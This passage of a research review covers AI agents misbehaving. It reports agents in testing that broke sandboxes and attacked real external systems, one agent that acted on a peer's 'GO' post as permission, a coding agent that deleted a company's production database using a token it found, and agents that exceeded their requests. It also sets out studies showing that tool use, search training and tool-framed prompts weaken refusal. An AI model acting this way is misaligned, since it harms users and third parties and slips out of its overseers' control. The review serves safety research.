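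Earlier events fit the same explanation. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. After a long search for alternatives, it tried to attack the package store. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking whether anyone had it. The note became the first post on a message board. An agent can't easily tell a broken task from a hard one, and training had rewarded some agents for getting round such obstacles, so persisting was a sensible way to seek a higher score.

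At Anthropic, too, the Opus 4.7 agents and the research model turned to the open internet after they failed to reach their simulated targets. The early Opus 4.6 model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.

Agents seem much less likely to act this way in ordinary products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the attack rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with a commercial product's harness and system prompt (standing instructions) instead of the brief, generic instructions it uses in research. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI's technical report attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to Codex's in another.

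A hundredfold drop is also relative to the starting rate. If 10% of research runs attacked infrastructure, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.1%, or ten attacks in every 10,000 runs. Developers now routinely run agents on that scale, and one agent's discovery can help all the others if they can share it.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of its incidents. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. Claude was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but was not forbidden to go online. It therefore mistook real companies for simulated targets, which are normally realistic in such exercises.

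By September Anthropic had withdrawn that judgment and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now found two faults in the models. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue (biased reasoning), and they were willing to risk harm for the sake of the task (recklessness).

The main evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers restart a model at a chosen point in the record, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the surrounding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the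 system was real. The model could therefore understand the clues, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from acting on them.

The evidence on the other two models is more mixed. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, which suggests that a better prompt might have prevented the damage. The research model's decision to stop, which looked like good judgment in July, may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking in September's reruns.

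AISI ran several models through the same exercise, which allows a comparison between them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in this direction less than 2% of the time. They were not entirely independent, since some agents reused what others had left behind, and the faulty prompts may not have affected the two models equally. Still, the exercise alone cannot easily explain the difference. The faulty prompts also cannot explain all of Mythos 5's conduct, because AISI saw it take unsanctioned actions even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

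OpenAI's message board also shows agents responding differently to the same situation. OpenAI quotes agents that saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and left. Another agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It apparently treated the post as permission, which a peer had no authority to give.

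The origin of such dispositions is less clear. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where agents could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, misbehaving more than it had before that training. This makes rewarded cheating a plausible contributor to the real incidents. But Anthropic found no single cause of biased reasoning in its actual training runs, and such reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

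The two explanations are compatible. A sealed network would have kept Anthropic's models away from real companies whatever their dispositions, and solvable tasks would have given OpenAI's agents less reason to leave their permitted environment. But such faults will recur, because testers make mistakes and many real-world settings have open connections and tasks that can't be done. An agent that behaves well only when its environment has no faults is therefore not safe to use widely. The faults in the tests gave the agents the opportunity to misbehave, and the resampling results are fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5, at least, was too ready to take it.

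### Rates in newer models

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran several models through them. In a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

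Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the trend continued in November with Mythos 5.2, which was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The incidents also raise the question of whether European law covers a developer's internal tests. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

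Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). That argument is probably easier to make for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

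## Damage and insecure code in ordinary work

Agents can do serious damage with the access they have, even though most never break into anyone else's systems. They may run a command that deletes data or uses up a machine's memory, or do more than the user asked. They may also write code that works but has a security flaw attackers could exploit, perhaps months later.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

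PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that the company's customers relied on.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, explains that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It came across login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also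 removed the backups stored on the same volume.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its database, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

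Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay for software. It also offered tokens limited to a single project, but the setup process made the most powerful kind the easiest to create.

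The agent was also at fault. Its standing instructions prohibited irreversible version-control commands unless the user asked for them. That rule didn't literally cover storage volumes, but it was plainly meant to prevent irreversible actions the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of its reasoning at the time, but the agent clearly took an irreversible step without checking what it would delete.

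### A program that ran out of memory

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to solve cryptography puzzles by writing and running Python. Each puzzle hid a short text behind a weak or misused cipher. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle. The model received 1 point for recovering the text, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer.

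After training without hints, the model solved 88% of the easier test puzzles at least once in eight tries. The paper's introduction gives the figure before training as 35%, but its tables imply 10%. The 35% may be the fairer comparison, because 10% matches the untrained model's score on the full set, which includes harder puzzles. The trained model was still unreliable, solving only 24% of the puzzles in at least five of its eight tries.

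At one point the agent wrote a program to put every possible six-character string into a single list. Even with only the 95 printable characters, there are about 735 billion such strings, which would fill more than four terabytes at one byte per character. The Python server ran the program, and its container, an isolated environment, ran out of memory and crashed. Without that isolation, the program could have stopped other people's work on the same machine.

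Trying every possibility is a sensible way to break a weak cipher when there are few possibilities, so this was an honest attempt at the task. The behavior may have had little to do with reinforcement learning, because before training, small models in the paper's tests also wrote programs that used a lot of memory. But the reward did little to discourage such programs. A program that crashed could not earn the points for running or for the right answer, but one that used nearly all the memory and then succeeded would have earned full marks.

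### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also complete its task properly but take unauthorised actions along the way. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call an agent "overeager" if, on a harmless request, it changes files or reads sensitive ones without authorisation. In one of their scenarios, a user asks for a script that moves an old database to a new layout, and the folder also contains a file with live passwords. A careful agent would make the script look up the password each time it runs. All four agents the paper shows on this task copied the password itself into their output. Such a script works, but anyone who gets a copy can log in to the database.

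SNARE contains 1,000 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach, with variations in whether the user allows the extra action, forbids it or doesn't mention it. Qu and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, 500 times for each combination, and scored the runs by fixed rules. Agents were overeager in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs. The rates for each combination, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
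|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.4 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 22.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 23.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8 | 25.8 | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| GLM-5 | 8.0 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 57.2 |

The harness explained 56% of the variation in how often agents were overeager, the model explained 21%, and particular pairings of harness and model explained the rest. For example, GLM-5 was overeager in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands.

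These rates are high partly by design. SNARE steers its runs towards scenarios that have already caused overreach, and adds wording or files that make overreach more likely. It also counts any unrequested file that the agent creates or deletes, even one the user wouldn't mind. On the 12 combinations it shares with an earlier, fixed-prompt benchmark, SNARE's average rate was 22.1%, compared with 9.8% on the earlier benchmark.

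*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on more routine jobs, such as completing a function, moving or deleting a file, and running code. Its benchmark has about 7,400 samples from 115 real software projects and covers 11 kinds of boundary violation. The tests included three open harnesses (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

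The violations differ greatly in seriousness. In code-writing tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 made unrequested changes in 59% of cases, but the measure there covers only the function's written description. More worryingly, smolagents with GPT-5 deleted files it should have kept in 24% of file-management cases. OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made needless changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, in 53% of cases where it only had to run or test code. The most common violation was reading too few or too many files, which reached 98.5%.

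Claude Code had the lowest average violation rate on code-writing tasks, at 3.8%, yet it left unrequested files behind in 79% of the run-or-test cases. A language model judged the agents on four of the 11 measures. It agreed with human annotators at least 92% of the time on three of them, but only 72% of the time on whether the agent had done what it was asked.

Do and colleagues also trace much of the behaviour to the harness. For example, OpenHands has one file tool for both reading and writing, so an agent that only needs to read can still edit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, written rules in the prompt barely changed the average violation rate, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Combining the rules with narrower tools chosen for each task lowered the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%. This suggests that many of these agents overreached because their tools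 made it easy, rather than because they lacked instructions to be careful.

### Why passing tests does not show that code is secure

Suppose an agent writes a web service that unpacks archives uploaded by users. The tests upload a few ordinary archives and check that the right files appear in the right folder. If the service doesn't check file names, an attacker can upload an archive containing a file whose name makes the service write outside that folder, perhaps over a system file. The tests miss this serious flaw because none of their archives contains a file with such a name.

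Tests of this kind show that a program works correctly on a few expected inputs. Security depends on how the program handles inputs that an attacker chooses, and there are far too many of those to test. An outcome reward based on ordinary tests therefore gives a secure program and an insecure one the same score.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often agents write code that works and how often that code is also secure. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each flaw and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

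In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded file. It wrote 33 checks of its own and found and fixed a bug with damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The model had read the uploaded file using a library's defaults, which let the file's author decide what kinds of program objects to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe option and passed.

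The six agents did best on flaws that good programming prevents anyway. When the risk was a memory error, which checking the length of an input can often prevent, 34.3% of their attempts produced code that was working and secure. When the risk was revealing information to the wrong person, only 0.7% did. Avoiding that flaw requires knowing who should see what, which the description did not state.

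The agents had not been told to write secure code, so Wu and colleagues reran four of them with one added sentence asking for it. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from about 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by at least 15 percentage points for two others, but by only about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even with the added sentence, more than half of the tasks ended without a working and secure solution.

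### How one flaw reaches later tasks

Agents often work in projects that already contain insecure code, and they tend to copy it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the known attack 91% of the time when the similar code was secure, and 42% of the time when it wasn't. The average drop across five models was 35.4 percentage points.

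The effect was much smaller when the surrounding code had no connection to the task. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web services. Insecure neighbouring services lowered the share of new services that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 points compared with no neighbours, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Repairing an old flaw may therefore also improve the code that agents write later.

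Some agents save the tools they build and reuse them, so a flaw can recur without being copied. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the user first asks the agent to unpack an ordinary archive, and the agent may write a tool for the job. The user then asks it to unpack an archive that might contain one of the malicious file names described above. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool was flawed in slightly more than half of these cases, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

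An agent can easily keep a flawed tool because the first task goes well. It saves the tool as working and has little reason to reread the code when it next needs to unpack an archive. Even if someone notices and repairs the damage from a later task, the same problem will recur until someone fixes the tool.

Agents can also pick up flawed tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. Any tool built this way could run the hidden code each time the agent used it. The code only had to go unnoticed, unlike the planted instructions covered later, which are meant to persuade the agent. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, 27 of 371 (7.3%), and GPT-4o refused one.

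### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess each project's safety first. The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many harmless projects the same instruction would make it reject. Still, such a large increase suggests the model could often recognise the danger but didn't assess it unless told to.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied this gap directly. They collected 328 records of agents doing something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. They then tested models from 2023 to 2025 in three ways:

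- Given a short description of the situation and the action, the models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time.
- Given the full record of what the agent had done, they recognised it 60% to 88% of the time.
- Placed in the agent's position just before the risky step, they acted safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

The gap is this large partly because of how the tests were designed. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The third was stricter, since an action passed only if a judging model gave it the highest safety score. The cases also came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

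The models' behaviour improved a lot without any new training, which is better evidence that they have knowledge they don't use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 18% of cases by default, in 55% when the prompt included safety guidance, and in 80% when the same model also served as a separate reviewer of each proposed action. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over poorly to agents because it has mostly used conversations.

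Newer models still show a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues asked agents to review the insecure code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written it that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. Anthropic found a comparable gap in Mythos 5 when it reran its test incidents.

### How often this happens in real use

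These benchmark rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in daily use, because researchers choose scenarios where harm is likely. The real frequency also depends on how often such situations arise. Suppose one task in 1,000 gives an agent an opportunity to do serious damage, and the agent does so in 20% of those cases. One task in 5,000 would then be harmful. If each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work set one task a week, there would be 7,000 harmful tasks every week. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the true figure could be far higher or lower.

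Wu and colleagues started from known vulnerabilities and favoured difficult ones, so their results don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. In another benchmark, which covers web applications, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Schreiber and Tippe found a much lower figure in real projects. They examined 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that were attributed to AI tools, and 12.1% contained at least one detectable weakness, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). That is probably an undercount, since some flaws are hard to detect, and it covers AI coding tools in general rather than agents alone.

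*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 547 confirmed failures reported on GitHub and concludes that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks rather than deliberate misuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits involving files, of which 39% were deletions. Among the reports that made clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it.

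These collections can't provide a rate either, because nobody counts the tasks that go well, and people are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a minor one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents and shows a rise in those that involved no attacker, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. But the use of coding agents has also grown greatly, so the risk per task may have fallen.

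## What training in tool use does to refusal

An agent's first protection against a harmful request is refusal. Models learn to refuse mostly in conversation, where the choice is between writing something harmful and declining to write it. A tool call doesn't look much like either, because it is short, often comes first in the agent's output, and can pass for harmless preparation. An agent may therefore decline to explain money laundering but still search for how to do it.

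### The same request with and without tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests both in plain conversation and with tools available and an instruction to act. All eight refused less often with tools, but the size of the drop varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, while Gemma-4-12B's fell from 93.5% to 78.0%. A safety test limited to conversation would not have revealed this difference, because the two models refused at nearly the same rate there.

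Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusal. Listing the tools in the prompt had a much larger effect, even when the model was told to answer in ordinary prose. That step alone accounted for 23% to 88% of the eventual drop in refusal, depending on the model and the rest of the prompt.

The researchers also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart in these numbers when tools were present, but a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it. Among the third of requests that registered as least harmful, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than without.

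Pan, Yang and colleagues (*Tool Specifications Matter*, 2026) trace part of the problem to the format of tool descriptions, which harnesses usually supply as rigidly structured data. They took a refusal signal found in conversations and measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher on it than a harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was 93% in conversation and 74% with tool descriptions in the prompt. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised it to 89%. Keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 78%, so the format seems to matter more than the content.

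Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches the model to act when it sees this format, because the training repeatedly pairs the format with taking action. That is plausible, but neither study can show it, because both examined finished models. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell which stage of training produced the gap.

### One model before and after search training

Yang and colleagues, at Oxford, Munich and Harvard, compared models before and after training. They published the study in October 2025 and again in a longer revision, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. The October version trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, to answer factual questions by searching either a copy of Wikipedia or the web. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each rollout's reward with a learned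 estimate of the expected reward. The revision adds GRPO and two larger Qwen models. The training questions were ordinary ones from two public collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

The researchers then gave the agents 299 one-sentence harmful requests from four public benchmarks, on subjects such as financial crime and fake news. A judging model scored how firmly each reply refused, how safe the whole answer was, and how safe each search query was. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. On the original five-point scale, the judge's query scores were within one point of human raters' scores 90% of the time.

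These are the scores for agents searching Wikipedia. The last row for each model comes from the version of the test that lowered its query safety most:

| Model and condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Query safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before search training | 91.8 | 92.5 | – |
| Qwen after, normal use | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen after, made to search before it could refuse | 71.8 | 65.4 | 22.7 |
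| Llama before search training | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Llama after, normal use | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama after, made to search before it could refuse | 74.0 | 73.2 | 12.6 |

In normal use, training changed refusal little. Qwen had learned during instruction tuning to redirect harmful requests to safer topics, and after search training it did the same with its search queries. When asked about money laundering, it searched for the legal consequences. But when the researchers made it search first, it ran three harmful searches in a row, each on a different stage of the crime.

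In normal use, the agents were less safe than their refusal scores suggest, because they declined harmful requests in words but searched for the harmful material anyway. Llama refused almost everything but scored only 41.3 for query safety. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the revision scored 94.5 for refusal and 22.8 for query safety. In one test, where a search directly followed a refusal, Qwen's refusal score stayed at 92.5 while its answer safety fell to 70.9.

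### How much of the drop comes from training

The study's headline percentages have changed between versions, although the scores behind them have not. The October version measured each fall against the distance to a very unsafe model. Its floor was a search agent trained in the same way from a base model, one that had never had instruction tuning, and that agent scored 10.7 for query safety. The revision measures the fall against zero:

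$$\frac{72.3-22.7}{72.3-10.7}\approx 81\%\qquad\qquad\frac{72.3-22.7}{72.3}\approx 69\%$$

The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has the new title but still gives a fall of up to 82.4%. Its figures for refusal and answer safety match the October calculation exactly. The revision's own figure for Qwen is 68.6%.

A bigger problem with the revised figure is that the revision's abstract describes the fall as relative to the instruction-tuned models, but 72.3 is the *trained* agent's score in normal use. Isolating the effect of training requires the instruction-tuned model's score when it also has to search first, which an appendix to the revision gives as 37.0 for Qwen and 22.5 for Llama.

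Qwen's trained agent averaged about 30 across the four main versions of the test with Wikipedia, and scored 22.7 in the worst. On that comparison, search training lowered Qwen's query safety by between 7 and 14 points, and making it search first lowered it far more. These differences are rough because the two sets of scores may come from different requests and different versions of the test.

Training still had some effect. In versions of both models saved over 200 training steps, query safety fell as accuracy on ordinary questions rose. The conference abstract reports a decline after as few as 50 steps. The researchers trained each configuration only once, but the decline appeared in both model families and under both algorithms.

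The likely reason is that queries that find answers tend to match the question closely, and the closest match to a harmful request is a harmful query. GRPO lowered query safety more than PPO did. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because GRPO credits all the text in a successful rollout equally.

### Why the reference model gives little protection

The penalty for drifting from the instruction-tuned model does not guarantee that the trained model will keep that model's refusals. The penalty is averaged over the training prompts, which here were all ordinary factual questions. If the model's replies to those questions stay close to the original, the penalty stays small even if its replies to harmful requests change a lot. Training changes weights that both kinds of reply depend on, so it can weaken refusal without increasing the penalty.

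Adding harmful prompts would not help much by itself. Suppose that training cuts a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 5%. Counting only the choice between refusing and complying, the divergence on those requests is

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.65$$

Yang and colleagues set β at 0.001 in their PPO runs. Even if every training prompt had been harmful, an almost complete loss of refusal would have lowered the reward by less than 0.003 points, while a correct answer earned about 1. A developer who wants to keep refusal without a much larger β has to include safety in the reward.

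### A penalty on harmful searches

Yang and colleagues changed the reward. They first looked for a pattern in a model's activations that distinguishes harmful queries from safe ones. They averaged the activations at the point where the model begins a query, separately for harmful and safe cases, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations.

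To test whether the direction affects what the model does, they shifted the instruction-tuned Qwen's activations along it while forcing the model to search first. Its query safety rose from 36.1 to 64.5, mostly because it added phrases about legal consequences or ethics to its queries. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with refusal instead put refusal phrases into the queries. The most effective search direction for Qwen was almost unrelated to the refusal direction, which fits the finding that an agent can refuse and search harmfully in the same reply.

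During training, a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model reads each rollout up to the start of a query. The reward then becomes

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\cos(h,d)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the frozen copy's activation at that point, $d$ is the harmful direction, and the cosine measures how closely the two align. The weight λ was 16 in the main results, but the alignments it multiplies are tiny. About 10% of Qwen's queries on ordinary questions fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average alignment of about 0.04, so such a query typically lost about 0.64 points.

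Because ordinary questions produce some penalties, the method needs no harmful training data, and it increases computation by only 0.3%. Question-answering accuracy barely changed. A penalty on a random direction did not improve safety. Training on harmful requests alone, with the penalty and no reward for answering, also failed because the model stopped searching or sent empty placeholder queries.

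With the penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 for query safety when made to search first, compared with 37.0 for the instruction-tuned model in the same test. For Llama the figures were 24.8 and 22.5. Yang and colleagues correctly say that the penalty restores the level of safety the models had before search training, but that level was low. They tested the penalty only against the kind of trigger they had used to find the problem, and someone who knew about the penalty might find a way round it.

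### Agents that were more harmful in normal use

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, reached a more worrying result without forcing any searches. They also used Qwen-2.5-7B, trained it on factual questions, and then measured the share of replies that a judging model labelled unsafe on three sets of harmful requests. The hardest set, WildTeaming, consists of requests written to get past refusal.

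| System (Qwen-2.5-7B) | Redteaming Resistance | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| Search agent, no further training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| Agent trained for correct answers, PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Agent trained for correct answers, GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% |
| Agent trained with SafeSearch, PPO | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

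Much of the apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues comes from what each team compared. On the first set of requests, most of the rise in harmful replies came from giving the untrained model a search tool, and PPO training then added about three points. Yang and colleagues found a similar-sized drop in safety in normal use, where Qwen's answer safety fell by three points with Wikipedia and four with the web. They put more weight on refusal, but a model can decline a request and still include something harmful in its reply.

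The findings still partly conflict. Zhan and colleagues found that a search tool alone nearly doubled Qwen's harmful replies on two of the three sets, while Yang and colleagues found that their trained agent with search answered about as safely as the original model without search. The teams used different requests, instructions and judges, any of which could explain the difference.

The two studies' results also differ for GRPO. In Zhan and colleagues' table, the agent trained with GRPO only for correct answers was less harmful than the untrained agent on all three sets, so training for accuracy doesn't always make a search agent more harmful. They had added a term to stabilise GRPO, which may have kept the model closer to its starting point.

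The SafeSearch remedy mixes about 12,000 harmful requests into 79,000 factual questions and scores the two kinds differently. A factual question earns the usual reward for a correct answer. For a well-formatted reply to a harmful request, the reward is

$$0.5\left[s+0.01\sum_{t}0.9^{\,t-1}v_t\right]$$

The value of $s$ is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. A reply that explains the law and suggests an alternative therefore earns more than a bare refusal. Each query $t$ contributes $v_t$, which is +1 if a judging model classifies the query as safe and −3.5 if not.

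An agent that makes one safe query, then one unsafe query, and ends with a safe answer rated 3 receives a reward of about 1.49, compared with about 1.51 if both queries had been safe. Despite this small difference, removing the query term raised the harmful rate on the first set of requests from 2.2% to 8.9%. One possible reason is that the term applies at the end of each query, so the algorithm can link the lower reward to the unsafe search.

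SafeSearch cut harmful replies by more than 90% for this model and kept its accuracy on factual questions. Part of the gain came from searching less. On StrongREJECT, the agent searched in 4.9% of cases, down from 68.6%. WildTeaming supplied training requests as well as test requests, so the result on that set may overstate the method's benefit. The 3-billion-parameter version improved less, and 48.9% of its replies to WildTeaming were still unsafe.

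### Pages that warn against harm

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, blocking unsafe queries lowered the harmful rate on the first set only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and filtering out unsafe documents had even less effect. These small effects suggest that the harmful content did not come mainly from the web.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) offer an explanation in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and sorted the pages by whether they discouraged the harmful act or helped with it. Eight open models answered the requests with and without a page, and a judging model rated each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). No attacker had altered the pages, and the models had no extra training, so the experiment isolates the effect of reading a page.

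The average was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with a page that actively helped. Even a page that opposed the act, such as a safety warning, raised it to 2.25. In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote a detailed one after reading emergency guidance for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and reporting. Pages on unrelated subjects had no such effect, and masking the keywords of the harmful subject restored refusal.

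The researchers argue that a relevant page makes the subject more prominent, and the model then supplies harmful details from what it already knows. This would explain why filters on queries and documents achieve so little. It also creates a trade-off, because the relevance that makes a search useful also raises the risk.

Harmfulness also depended on when the agent fetched the page. It was 2.66 when the agent fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it had done so in an earlier, harmless exchange. Nawal and colleagues think that an agent becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. Being made to search first may have weakened refusal in Yang and colleagues' agents for the same reason.

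### Requests phrased as tool operations

Wording a harmful request as tool operations can make an agent less likely to refuse it, even before the agent has read any other material. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 pairs of prompts, each pair stating the same harmful purpose once directly and once as operations for tools to carry out. When the prompts also cast the model as an agent, the refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

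Compliance exceeded 50% for requests involving fraud or discrimination, but the models still refused most requests for hate speech. The harm in hate speech is in the wording itself, while fraud can consist of steps that each look like ordinary office work and are criminal only because of the purpose connecting them. Models that learned refusal from harmful text would therefore be expected to refuse harms like fraud less reliably.

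### Frontier models and code

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 70 billion weights, small by current standards. Tests that included commercial models suggest that they have the same weaknesses, but to widely varying degrees. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, pages opposing the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.45 for the open models and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tool phrasing lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate by 11 points and GPT-OSS-20b's by 40.

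Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models in regulated fields such as finance and employment, and found cases where a model refused in its text while making the forbidden tool call. Changing the wording of the standing instructions shifted the share of interactions without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. So even large commercial models did not refuse tool calls at a fixed rate, and whoever writes the harness can influence that rate considerably.

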